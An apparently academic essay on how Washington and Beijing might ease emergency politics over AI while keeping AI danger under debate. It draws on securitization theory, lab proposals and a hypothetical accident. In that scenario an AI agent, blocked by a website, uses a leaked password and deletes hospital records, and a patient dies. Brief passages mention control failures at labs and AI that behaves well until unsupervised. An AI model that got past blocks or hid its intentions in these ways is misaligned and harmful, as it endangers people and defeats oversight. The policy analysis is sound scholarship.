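In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment, the Canadian education technology writer Downes (2026) interprets the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The word "evolving" partly supports this reading, since the companies that want to pass a limit would help decide when it moves. The second principle would still have some effect if an outside body judged the safeguards, because a company would then have to persuade that body before going on. As a voluntary agreement among competitors, the principle depends on each company trusting the others' tests.

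The proposal is meant to address the fear of losing control. It leaves the American fear of China in place, and even draws on it, because Altman and Brockman also view AI through a "national" lens and describe the most capable systems as vital to countries' security. An agreement among American laboratories would not bind Chinese ones. If it became a condition for buying American chips, Beijing would probably see it as another form of containment.

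In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer and that companies had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. He also wrote that declining to build AI at all would put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, sets out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic is taking without waiting for a law. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

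Amodei proposes a small action, a training delay, while the other proposals offer principles. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. The delay would gain less time than it seems to because smaller-scale research would continue and competitors would not wait. Anthropic could reply that it would be strange to expect one company to stop the whole field, and that a law would bind its competitors too.

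Outsiders have only the company's word for the delay, and a Chinese official would have no reason to trust it. Amodei gives the best argument against leaving the checking to companies. In the essay that Axios quotes, he ranks AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk, because they control the data centres and the expertise, and they reach tens or hundreds of millions of users.

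Pacing resolves the fear of losing control only if developers use the time to find better methods of control, so it is at most a step towards a solution. Its effect on the other two fears depends on China. If the United States slows down because it is ahead, it needs to stay ahead, and the chip controls become part of its safety policy. The Chinese fear then grows the longer the United States holds back. Salib's mutual deal would avoid this, but neither company's proposal gives China a reason to join one.

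### The dispute over "AI as Normal Technology"

In "AI as Normal Technology", which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI does not belong in emergency politics. They offer other ways to handle the harm it can do, rather than a deal between the powers.

"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It distinguishes better AI methods, products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products, which people often confuse. Methods can improve quickly while adoption takes decades, because organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around many small motors. Adoption is even slower in medicine and other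 fields where mistakes kill people, because regulators and cautious managers hold it back. The gradual pace gives society time to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change things in the world. A very capable system has only the power that people give it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to limit that power because an unreliable agent is a liability. Engineers already have methods for this, such as monitoring a program, giving it only the access it needs, and designing it to fail safely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

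Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm and recover from it. If criminals use AI to write convincing phishing emails, the best defences are in email systems and browsers, where companies already stop phishing by people. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through export controls, licences and bans on open models. They think such rules are hard to enforce, concentrate power in the companies that remain, and create single points of failure.

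In July 2025 the AI Futures Project replied with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", arguing that people had taken up chatbots much faster than earlier technologies, even in medicine and law, which were supposed to adopt them slowly. Its forecasters saw no reason why AI progress should pause near the human level. They also thought that supervision fails when a system is cleverer than its supervisors, and that such a system may behave well until it no longer has to. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments to wait for evidence that would arrive too late. Other critics say more bluntly that their essay denies the danger.

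Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control speculative, but they do not deny it outright. They want research into it and recommend measures that would help even if they are wrong about the pace. In November 2025, members of the two camps published a joint statement. They agreed that very powerful general AI would not be a normal technology if it were built and released soon, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure. They still disagree mainly about whether very powerful general AI is close.

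The incidents of 2026 are evidence both for and against this. The standard methods of control that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on failed at OpenAI and Anthropic, companies with large safety teams. But the damage was minor, and Anthropic responded as an ordinary engineer would, by cutting off live internet access during its evaluations. The public did not hear about some cases for months, which is also a familiar kind of failure, one that aviation's incident-reporting rules were designed to prevent.

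Amodei's statement that AI has been advancing drastically fast does little to settle his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that methods can improve quickly. AI research itself is the exception that should worry them. A laboratory that uses its newest model to build the next one does not have to retrain nurses or satisfy a medical regulator first, so slow adoption elsewhere would not hold it back. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to this use, which suggests that Amodei sees the same weakness in their argument.

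The June directive against Anthropic's models shows what their advice would change. Cutting off foreign users was a nonproliferation measure. Under a resilience policy, officials would have focused on getting flaws repaired in the software that the model could attack, for users of every nationality.

"AI as Normal Technology", if followed consistently, would also remove much of the reason for the chip controls. That would come closer to answering China's grievance than anything the two companies have proposed. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. An American official could agree with everything they wrote about hospitals, banks and phishing and still keep the controls out of fear of what the Chinese army will do with AI.

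## Which form could ease US–China emergency politics and keep AI danger on the agenda

No agreement now on offer would answer the American fear of China's army, the Chinese fear of containment and the shared fear of losing control of AI together. The two governments therefore have to choose among ways out of emergency politics that leave something unsolved. Hansen does not rank her four forms, so comparing them takes standards from outside her article. In this case a good exit would meet four conditions:

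1. The two states use fewer exceptional measures against each other.
2. People still debate the dangers of AI openly, and someone still pays for work on them.
3. The arrangement survives a shock, such as a deadly accident, and a change of government.
4. It does not depend on trust between the rivals or on technical solutions that nobody has.

The first condition concerns steps outside the ordinary rules, such as secret directives or bans by nationality. Tariffs and lawsuits can continue under it. The second has two parts because one can hold without the other. For example, a testing institute can keep its budget after ministers stop mentioning what it tests for. In the fourth, trust means believing in the other side's good intentions. A government does not need such trust when it can check whether a promise is being kept, or when the other side has its own reasons to keep it.

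### When emergency measures are justified

The first condition assumes that fewer emergency measures are better. In *Symposium introduction*, Rita Floyd outlines her Theory of Just Securitization, which holds that this depends on the threat. If something real endangers people's survival, treating it as a security matter can be morally right, and ending that treatment too early can be wrong. In a talk on the theory, Floyd said that desecuritization must happen once real threats have been neutralized. Officials then have to undo the emergency measures as well as change their language, and help repair relations so that the peace lasts.

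She also has rules for the period before that point. Officials must aim their measures at the threat, choose the least harmful ones available, and respect even suspects' rights. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models breaks these rules because it cut off foreigners whom nobody suspected of anything. The chip controls come closer to meeting them because they restrict goods an army would need. So Washington could drop its worst measures against China without first deciding that China is harmless.

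Floyd's rules also apply to the danger from AI itself. In *When is securitization morally required*, she argues that a duty to securitize arises only after someone has tried a feasible, less harmful option and it has demonstrably failed. Securitizing earlier is permissible if it has the best chance of success. The United States has not yet tried a comprehensive federal law on advanced AI, so by her argument nobody has a duty to declare an AI emergency there.

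The weak point in Floyd's checklist is its requirement that the threat be real. In *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Rataj (2022) objects that rivals in a security dilemma cannot judge each other's abilities and intentions with any certainty. AI makes this worse because laboratories can hide their best models. Wæver avoids the problem by refusing any universal rule. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, Hansen quotes him as accepting that responsible people will occasionally have to securitize "in order to block the worst". Politicians must then make that judgement themselves and answer for it. Floyd's checklist is still useful for sorting measures, even when nobody can agree about the threat.

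### An accident in Ohio

Suppose a trading company in Shenzhen runs an AI agent that compares the prices of medical supplies. When a supplier's website blocks it, the agent finds a password in a public file, uses it, and ends up inside the network of a hospital group in Ohio. It deletes thousands of files there as duplicates, including the records nurses use to check drug doses. Eleven hospitals switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere, and a patient dies on the longer drive.

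American investigators trace the traffic to Shenzhen within a day. They cannot yet tell whether it comes from an accident or an attack, and they know that hackers with links to the Chinese state are already inside other American networks. Only the company's engineers have seen the agent's logs.

What happens next depends on which form of desecuritization the two governments have used to leave emergency politics. The table shows a verdict on each form, and the reasons are in the four versions of the story.

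| Form | Fewer exceptional measures? | AI danger debated and funded? | Survives a shock or a new government? | Works without trust or missing solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing | Yes, while the silence lasts | No | No | Yes |
| Replacement | Partly; many turn on new targets | Partly; mainly misuse | While both fear the same enemy | Mostly |
| Rearticulation | Yes | Yes, unless leaders declare the danger solved | Better than the others | No, except on narrow questions |
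| Change through stabilization | Partly; chip controls stay | Depends on what each country does at home | Partly; precise written rules last best | Yes |

### If both governments keep quiet

A summit is two weeks away, and neither government wants to lose it. The company's lawyers call the hospital group's lawyers, and the Chinese embassy privately contacts the State Department. The hospitals tell reporters about a "network outage". The company pays, under a settlement that bars both sides from discussing it. Washington imposes no sanctions, and no official asks how many other companies run the same agent.

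For some months, silence seems to meet the first condition, easing US–China emergency politics. The two governments don't have to trust each other, as long as both want quiet. An official might defend the silence as one of Hansen's strategic time-outs, but in her HIV/AIDS example the cure came first, whereas here the faulty agent is still running elsewhere.

Eight months later, a former engineer at the company publishes the logs. The public learns about a death and a cover-up on the same day, and members of Congress who might have asked for a safety rule ask for sanctions instead. Silencing fails the third condition because it depends on nobody talking, and employees of AI companies often talked in 2026.

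### If they blame a common enemy

In the second version, the FBI calls China's Ministry of Public Security and asks for help against criminals. The request suits both governments because criminals represent neither of them. They announce a joint investigation into unknown hackers who took over a Chinese company's agent, and they keep the logs secret as evidence. The two police forces exchange lists of suspicious accounts, and everyone who rents an agent has to show identity papers. Chinese police also arrest two programmers who had criticized the government online.

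Because no hacker was involved, the new measures do not fix the fault in the agent. Replacement keeps one part of the danger, deliberate misuse, on the agenda and funds the policing of it. Work on systems that go wrong without a culprit would need another sponsor. Exceptional measures between the states decrease, but new ones are imposed on people who have less power to resist them.

Replacement is more durable. After the Soviet Union fell, China and Russia formed a "strategic partnership" in 1996. In the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, they came to share a list of threats, the "three evils" of terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. The list has outlasted several presidents in both countries. Bourbeau and Vuori class the reconciliation as rearticulation because the old antagonism had ended, though sharing a list of enemies is also partly replacement.

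But Beijing and Moscow don't suspect each other of running the separatists they face, whereas the United States and China routinely suspect each other of running hackers. If the next attack on a hospital comes from a group whose leader once worked for Chinese intelligence, Washington will see it as the work of its rival rather than of a common enemy.

### If they had already settled the matter

In the third version, the two countries signed a treaty on AI agents some years before the accident. The Shenzhen company calls its own regulator, as the treaty requires, and the regulator calls a joint office that both countries staff. Inspectors read the logs and publish a report within a month. The company's insurer pays the hospitals and the patient's family. Both countries switch off agents of that type until a corrected version passes the joint office's test.

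A Cold War case suggests that a narrow settlement of this kind is possible. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, partly under a 1972 convention on damage by space objects, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid three million. The two governments belonged to hostile alliances, and détente was over by the time they settled. It helped that the debris fell on Canadian soil, where Canadians could examine it. The evidence about an AI agent may exist only on a company's servers, so a treaty would have to specify who gets the logs and how quickly.

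Courts and insurers know how to deal with a damaged hospital, but nobody yet has the tests and inspections that would settle the larger fears about AI. As a general answer to AI danger, rearticulation therefore fails the fourth condition. It could also weaken the second. If ministers sign a treaty and then tell voters that AI is now safe, public concern and research funding may both fall, and the settlement would have turned into silencing.

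### If they had agreed how to manage it

In the last version the rivalry continues, but the two governments have written down which incidents they will report and how quickly the other side must answer. The company tells its regulator, and a Chinese duty officer calls an American one that night. The Chinese side says when the agent entered the network and how to lock it out, but withholds the details of how it got in, and the American officer notes this.

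Washington then tells the public that a Chinese company's agent caused the damage and that it has found no sign of a state attack. It bars the agent from American networks under a safety rule that also covers American companies' agents. The chip controls do not change. Officials on both sides still suspect the worst of each other, and they argue for a year about whether the company reported promptly.

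This meets the fourth condition, since the Chinese government has its own reason to call: it does not want the accident mistaken for an attack. It only partly meets the first, because the old controls remain. The Cold War record on the third is mixed. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 has kept working through every change of government since, while the vague principles of 1972 were in dispute within a few years. Specific duties that officials can carry out without their leaders seem to last longest. The present US–China channel does not yet work that way, and by Bessent's own account relations depend on the friendship of two presidents, one of whom must leave office in January 2029.

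Stabilization could meet or fail the second condition, because two governments that manage a conflict well may prefer to do it in private. From 1969, Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, ran much of détente through a back channel that bypassed the State Department. Similarly, if the two duty officers settle everything between them, the hospitals may never learn what happened to their files.

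The incident would be harder to handle if the countries were reversed and the damage were in a Chengdu hospital. Washington would be reluctant to describe a working attack, the company's lawyers would worry about admitting fault, and Chinese censors would decide how much the patient's family heard. An agreement has to work in that direction too, or Beijing will soon stop answering Washington's calls.

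### Stabilize the rivalry, argue about the technology

Change through stabilization fails none of the four conditions, but it does not ensure the second. Under the strongest proposal, therefore, Washington and Beijing would treat each other as rivals to be managed, and people inside each country would also keep treating AI danger as an open political problem. No government has proposed this whole package, although several parts exist.

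The first part is a precise agreement on accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted a convention on early notification, which requires a state to tell others the time, place and nature of any nuclear accident that could affect them. Both superpowers signed. Notice of accidents with nuclear weapons was left voluntary, which made the convention easier to accept. An AI agreement could likewise require notice of accidents with civilian systems and leave military ones for later.

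The second part concerns the chip controls. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, asks both countries to define the areas where cooperation is impossible and then stop expanding them. Applied to chips, this would mean that Washington keeps its controls but publishes the criteria and reviews the controls on a fixed schedule, so that it does not announce new rules on the day of a summit. Beijing would do the same with its controls on gallium and germanium. Both countries would still restrict exports, but more predictably.

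Xiao thinks that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way forward, which would violate the fourth condition. But most of the steps Xiao lists do not require trust. Anyone can see whether a published limit has changed, or whether an official channel stayed open during a crisis. The precedent Xiao cites is the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, which the two governments reached despite their suspicion because each wanted it.

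The third part is domestic. Companies would have to report serious failures to a regulator within days, the regulator would publish a summary, and legislators would debate it. Rules would depend on what a system can do rather than on the nationality of its users or maker. In the Ohio case, Congress would hold hearings on agents that use stolen passwords. American companies would also have to answer questions, which would make it harder to treat the accident as a purely Chinese crime.

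A fourth part would make the shocks smaller. If an AI agent deleted the files of a hospital that can run for a week without its network, work would be delayed, but perhaps no patients would die. Bourbeau and Vuori suggest that such resilience can help to "lock in" an issue's place outside security politics. They also warn that it can do the opposite if governments present it as the defence of a way of life. A rule about backup copies is unlikely to have that effect, but a national campaign to prepare for Chinese AI might.

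Whether the package would survive a new president depends partly on people outside government. Enhager argues in *Spaces of desecuritisation* that scholars have wrongly treated audiences as passive, when ordinary people help create the conditions for an issue to leave security politics. Enhager describes how 30,000 to 60,000 Palestinians regularly enter Israel by informal routes despite the separation wall. Programmers in China and the United States already repair the same open-source software, and they could explain a faulty AI agent to each other faster than two ministries could. Informal contacts have not ended the conflict Enhager studied, so they are better seen as supporting an agreement than as replacing one.

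### Can two opposite moves make a conflict worse?

Under this package, politicians would ease US–China emergency politics while keeping AI danger on the agenda. Austin and Beaulieu-Brossard (2017), in *(De)securitisation dilemmas*, argue that people often securitize and desecuritize at the same time, and that researchers have missed this because they treat the two as mutually exclusive. They warn that the combination may bring more violence into security politics and make long conflicts worse. They also argue that desecuritization does not by itself lead to a morally better outcome.

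They cite Barack Obama's 2015 speech defending the nuclear deal with Iran. Obama asked Americans to treat the Iranian programme as something to negotiate about, but he also kept the option of military force and denounced Iran's hardliners. Three years later Donald Trump left the deal, and by 2026 the two countries were at war. Obama's mixed message need not have caused any of this, since a successor who disliked the deal could have left it whatever Obama had said. But the case shows that partly calming a conflict may leave the next government little to build on.

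The US and China already face a version of this problem, since the new chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the friendly words were meant to cover for the rule, and would then discount later ones, including a truthful call about a hospital.

The answer depends on whether AI danger stays on the agenda as a political issue or as a security threat. Keeping it in open debate politicizes it without requiring anyone to claim emergency powers, so in principle this approach combines desecuritization with ordinary politics. Wæver's example of Europe and its past suggests that even desecuritizing a rivalry while securitizing something else can calm a conflict, if what people fear is something that all sides have done.

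Keeping warnings about AI separate from hostility toward China will be hard in practice. A senator who wants a safety law will find that a speech about a Chinese AI agent killing an American patient is more persuasive than one about a flaw in software permissions. Applying the same rules to domestic and foreign systems would not prevent such speeches, but it would limit the damage, because every attack on a Chinese company would then raise questions about American ones. Austin and Beaulieu-Brossard's warning therefore applies most to a version of the package in which leaders stoke fear of AI to win support at home, and least to one that works through routine reports.

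### Does calm reward Beijing?

Harding (2026), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, makes the hawkish case in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*. Writing about the May summit, he lists industrial espionage, stolen intellectual property, smuggled chips and hacked infrastructure, and finds it ironic that Beijing asks both sides to honour their words. The White House told its delegation to throw away everything it had picked up in China, presumably for fear of spying. He argues that the administration should refuse Chinese trade and investment proposals unless they clearly pose no risk or a manageable one, and hold Beijing to account for every commitment it breaks.

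His most specific worry is about the phrase "strategic stability". China could call American arms sales to Taiwan a breach of the agreed stability and present its own retaliation as a response. A general promise of calm would then give Beijing an argument whenever Washington did something Beijing disliked.

This is a good reason to keep the promises narrow. A duty to report an AI accident within a day does not give anyone a claim about Taiwan. Harding does not ask for a break with China either. He calls the summit a successful "maintenance check", lists predictability among its results, and expects future meetings to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. Wæver wrote something similar about the Cold War, though Harding would be unlikely to want to make the Communist Party feel secure.

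The hawks' stronger objection to publishing the terms of the chip controls is that Chinese companies can stockpile chips if they know when a rule will take effect. Washington could address this by publishing its criteria and the dates of its reviews while keeping the outcome confidential until the last day. Some surprise would remain, and Beijing would complain about it.

In the Ohio case, China's phone call lets American officials learn on the first night how to lock the agent out, which they could not have learned through sanctions. A hawk who said that China had got away with a death just by calling would underrate that information. A government that wanted to disguise attacks as accidents could abuse the arrangement once or twice. But after a third accident in a year, all in hospitals, American officials would see a pattern in the times and places China itself had reported.

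The package does not depend on China being harmless, and none of this shows that it is. Floyd's rule for ending a securitization does not apply while the threat persists, but under her rules for choosing measures, a ban on one faulty agent is still better than a ban on everything Chinese.

### Does costly action need alarm?

People who fear losing control of AI may have the opposite complaint, that ordinary politics cannot produce strong enough policies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that securitization is likely to widen the range of policies the public finds acceptable, and they doubt that governments could take full control of powerful models without it. As an extreme example of such policies, they cite Nick Bostrom's discussion of mass surveillance to stop people from building destructive technologies.

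Alarm may be necessary for drastic action, but it is not enough. Climate policy is the best-studied test of this. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) finds that the climate debate, though full of talk of crisis and apocalypse, rarely led to exceptional measures. Governments mostly produced piecemeal, technocratic solutions of the kind associated with risk management. The 2023 warning about extinction from AI met a similar response.

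Ordinary politics has also produced expensive rules after a shock. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year, without emergency powers, Congress passed a law that made companies show a drug was safe before selling it. Many people were alarmed, but it mattered that Congress responded through ordinary legislation, which companies could object to and Congress could later amend.

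The comparison is weaker for a danger that may come without smaller accidents first. The drug law worked because the deaths came one at a time and chemists knew how to test a solvent. If the first serious loss of control over AI were irreversible, a policy that waits for accidents would fail, and the people who want emergency powers now would have been right. But such powers currently go to officials who use them mainly against foreigners.

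One option lies outside Hansen's four forms. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) describes leaders managing an issue as a permanent risk, without declaring an emergency or returning the issue to normal bargaining. Officials who riskify an issue try to change the conditions that make harm possible instead of fighting an enemy. For Ohio this would mean limits on what any agent may do with a password, regular drills in the hospitals and a standing budget for testing. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, explain that long-term precaution replaces emergency action here, and they cite COVID-19 restrictions as measures that people accepted because the authorities explained them openly. Many people never accepted those restrictions, however. Riskification would keep work on AI danger funded and would not require the US and China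 to trust each other. Corry says that it has its own dangers. Officials who must manage a risk permanently have no obvious moment to hand back their powers, and specialists may end up making decisions that voters ought to debate.

### Who can hold the debate?

The second condition, open debate, is hard to apply to China. Vuori (2008), in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation*, argues that securitization theory can describe non-democratic states if scholars examine what a security claim is used to do. Leaders may make one to win permission for a measure, justify what they have already done, or keep subordinates in line. Vuori and Bourbeau treat security as a status that changes people's rights and duties. Observers can look for that status in China even without a free press. For example, they can check whether a hospital reports a faulty AI agent to the health ministry or to the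 security police, and whether scientists may publish the logs.

By this standard, China could meet a reduced version of the second condition. Its scientists could publish and argue about failures, ministries could pay for safety research, and companies could report accidents without being treated as disloyal. The patient's family in Chengdu would still have no way to campaign. Notices to Washington might help a little, because an American regulator could publish what the Chinese one had sent. Many Soviet citizens first heard about Chernobyl from foreign radio, though China's internet controls would make it harder for foreign reports to reach people today.

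The United States has the institutions for debate, but the public often lacks the information. Hansen calls an audience's acceptance of a security claim "a leap of faith" because of secrecy. The framework for reviewing new AI models remains unpublished, and voters cannot dispute a test when they can only infer that it exists. Releasing old test results on a fixed date would do little harm to security, since few models stay near the frontier for more than a year.

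Companies are the hardest case because they are usually the first to know about AI failures. Hansen's point about exposing hidden practices also covers private groups, such as the armed volunteers who patrolled the US–Mexican border long before officials spoke of a threat there. AI companies are in a similar position when they alone decide which users to block and which accidents to disclose, but their decisions are harder for researchers to observe than patrols in the open desert. Even a government may wait months to learn of an incident, as Australia's did after the Medicare breach. Officials in Washington and Beijing can share over a phone line only what they have been told, so a legal duty on companies to report must come before most other measures.
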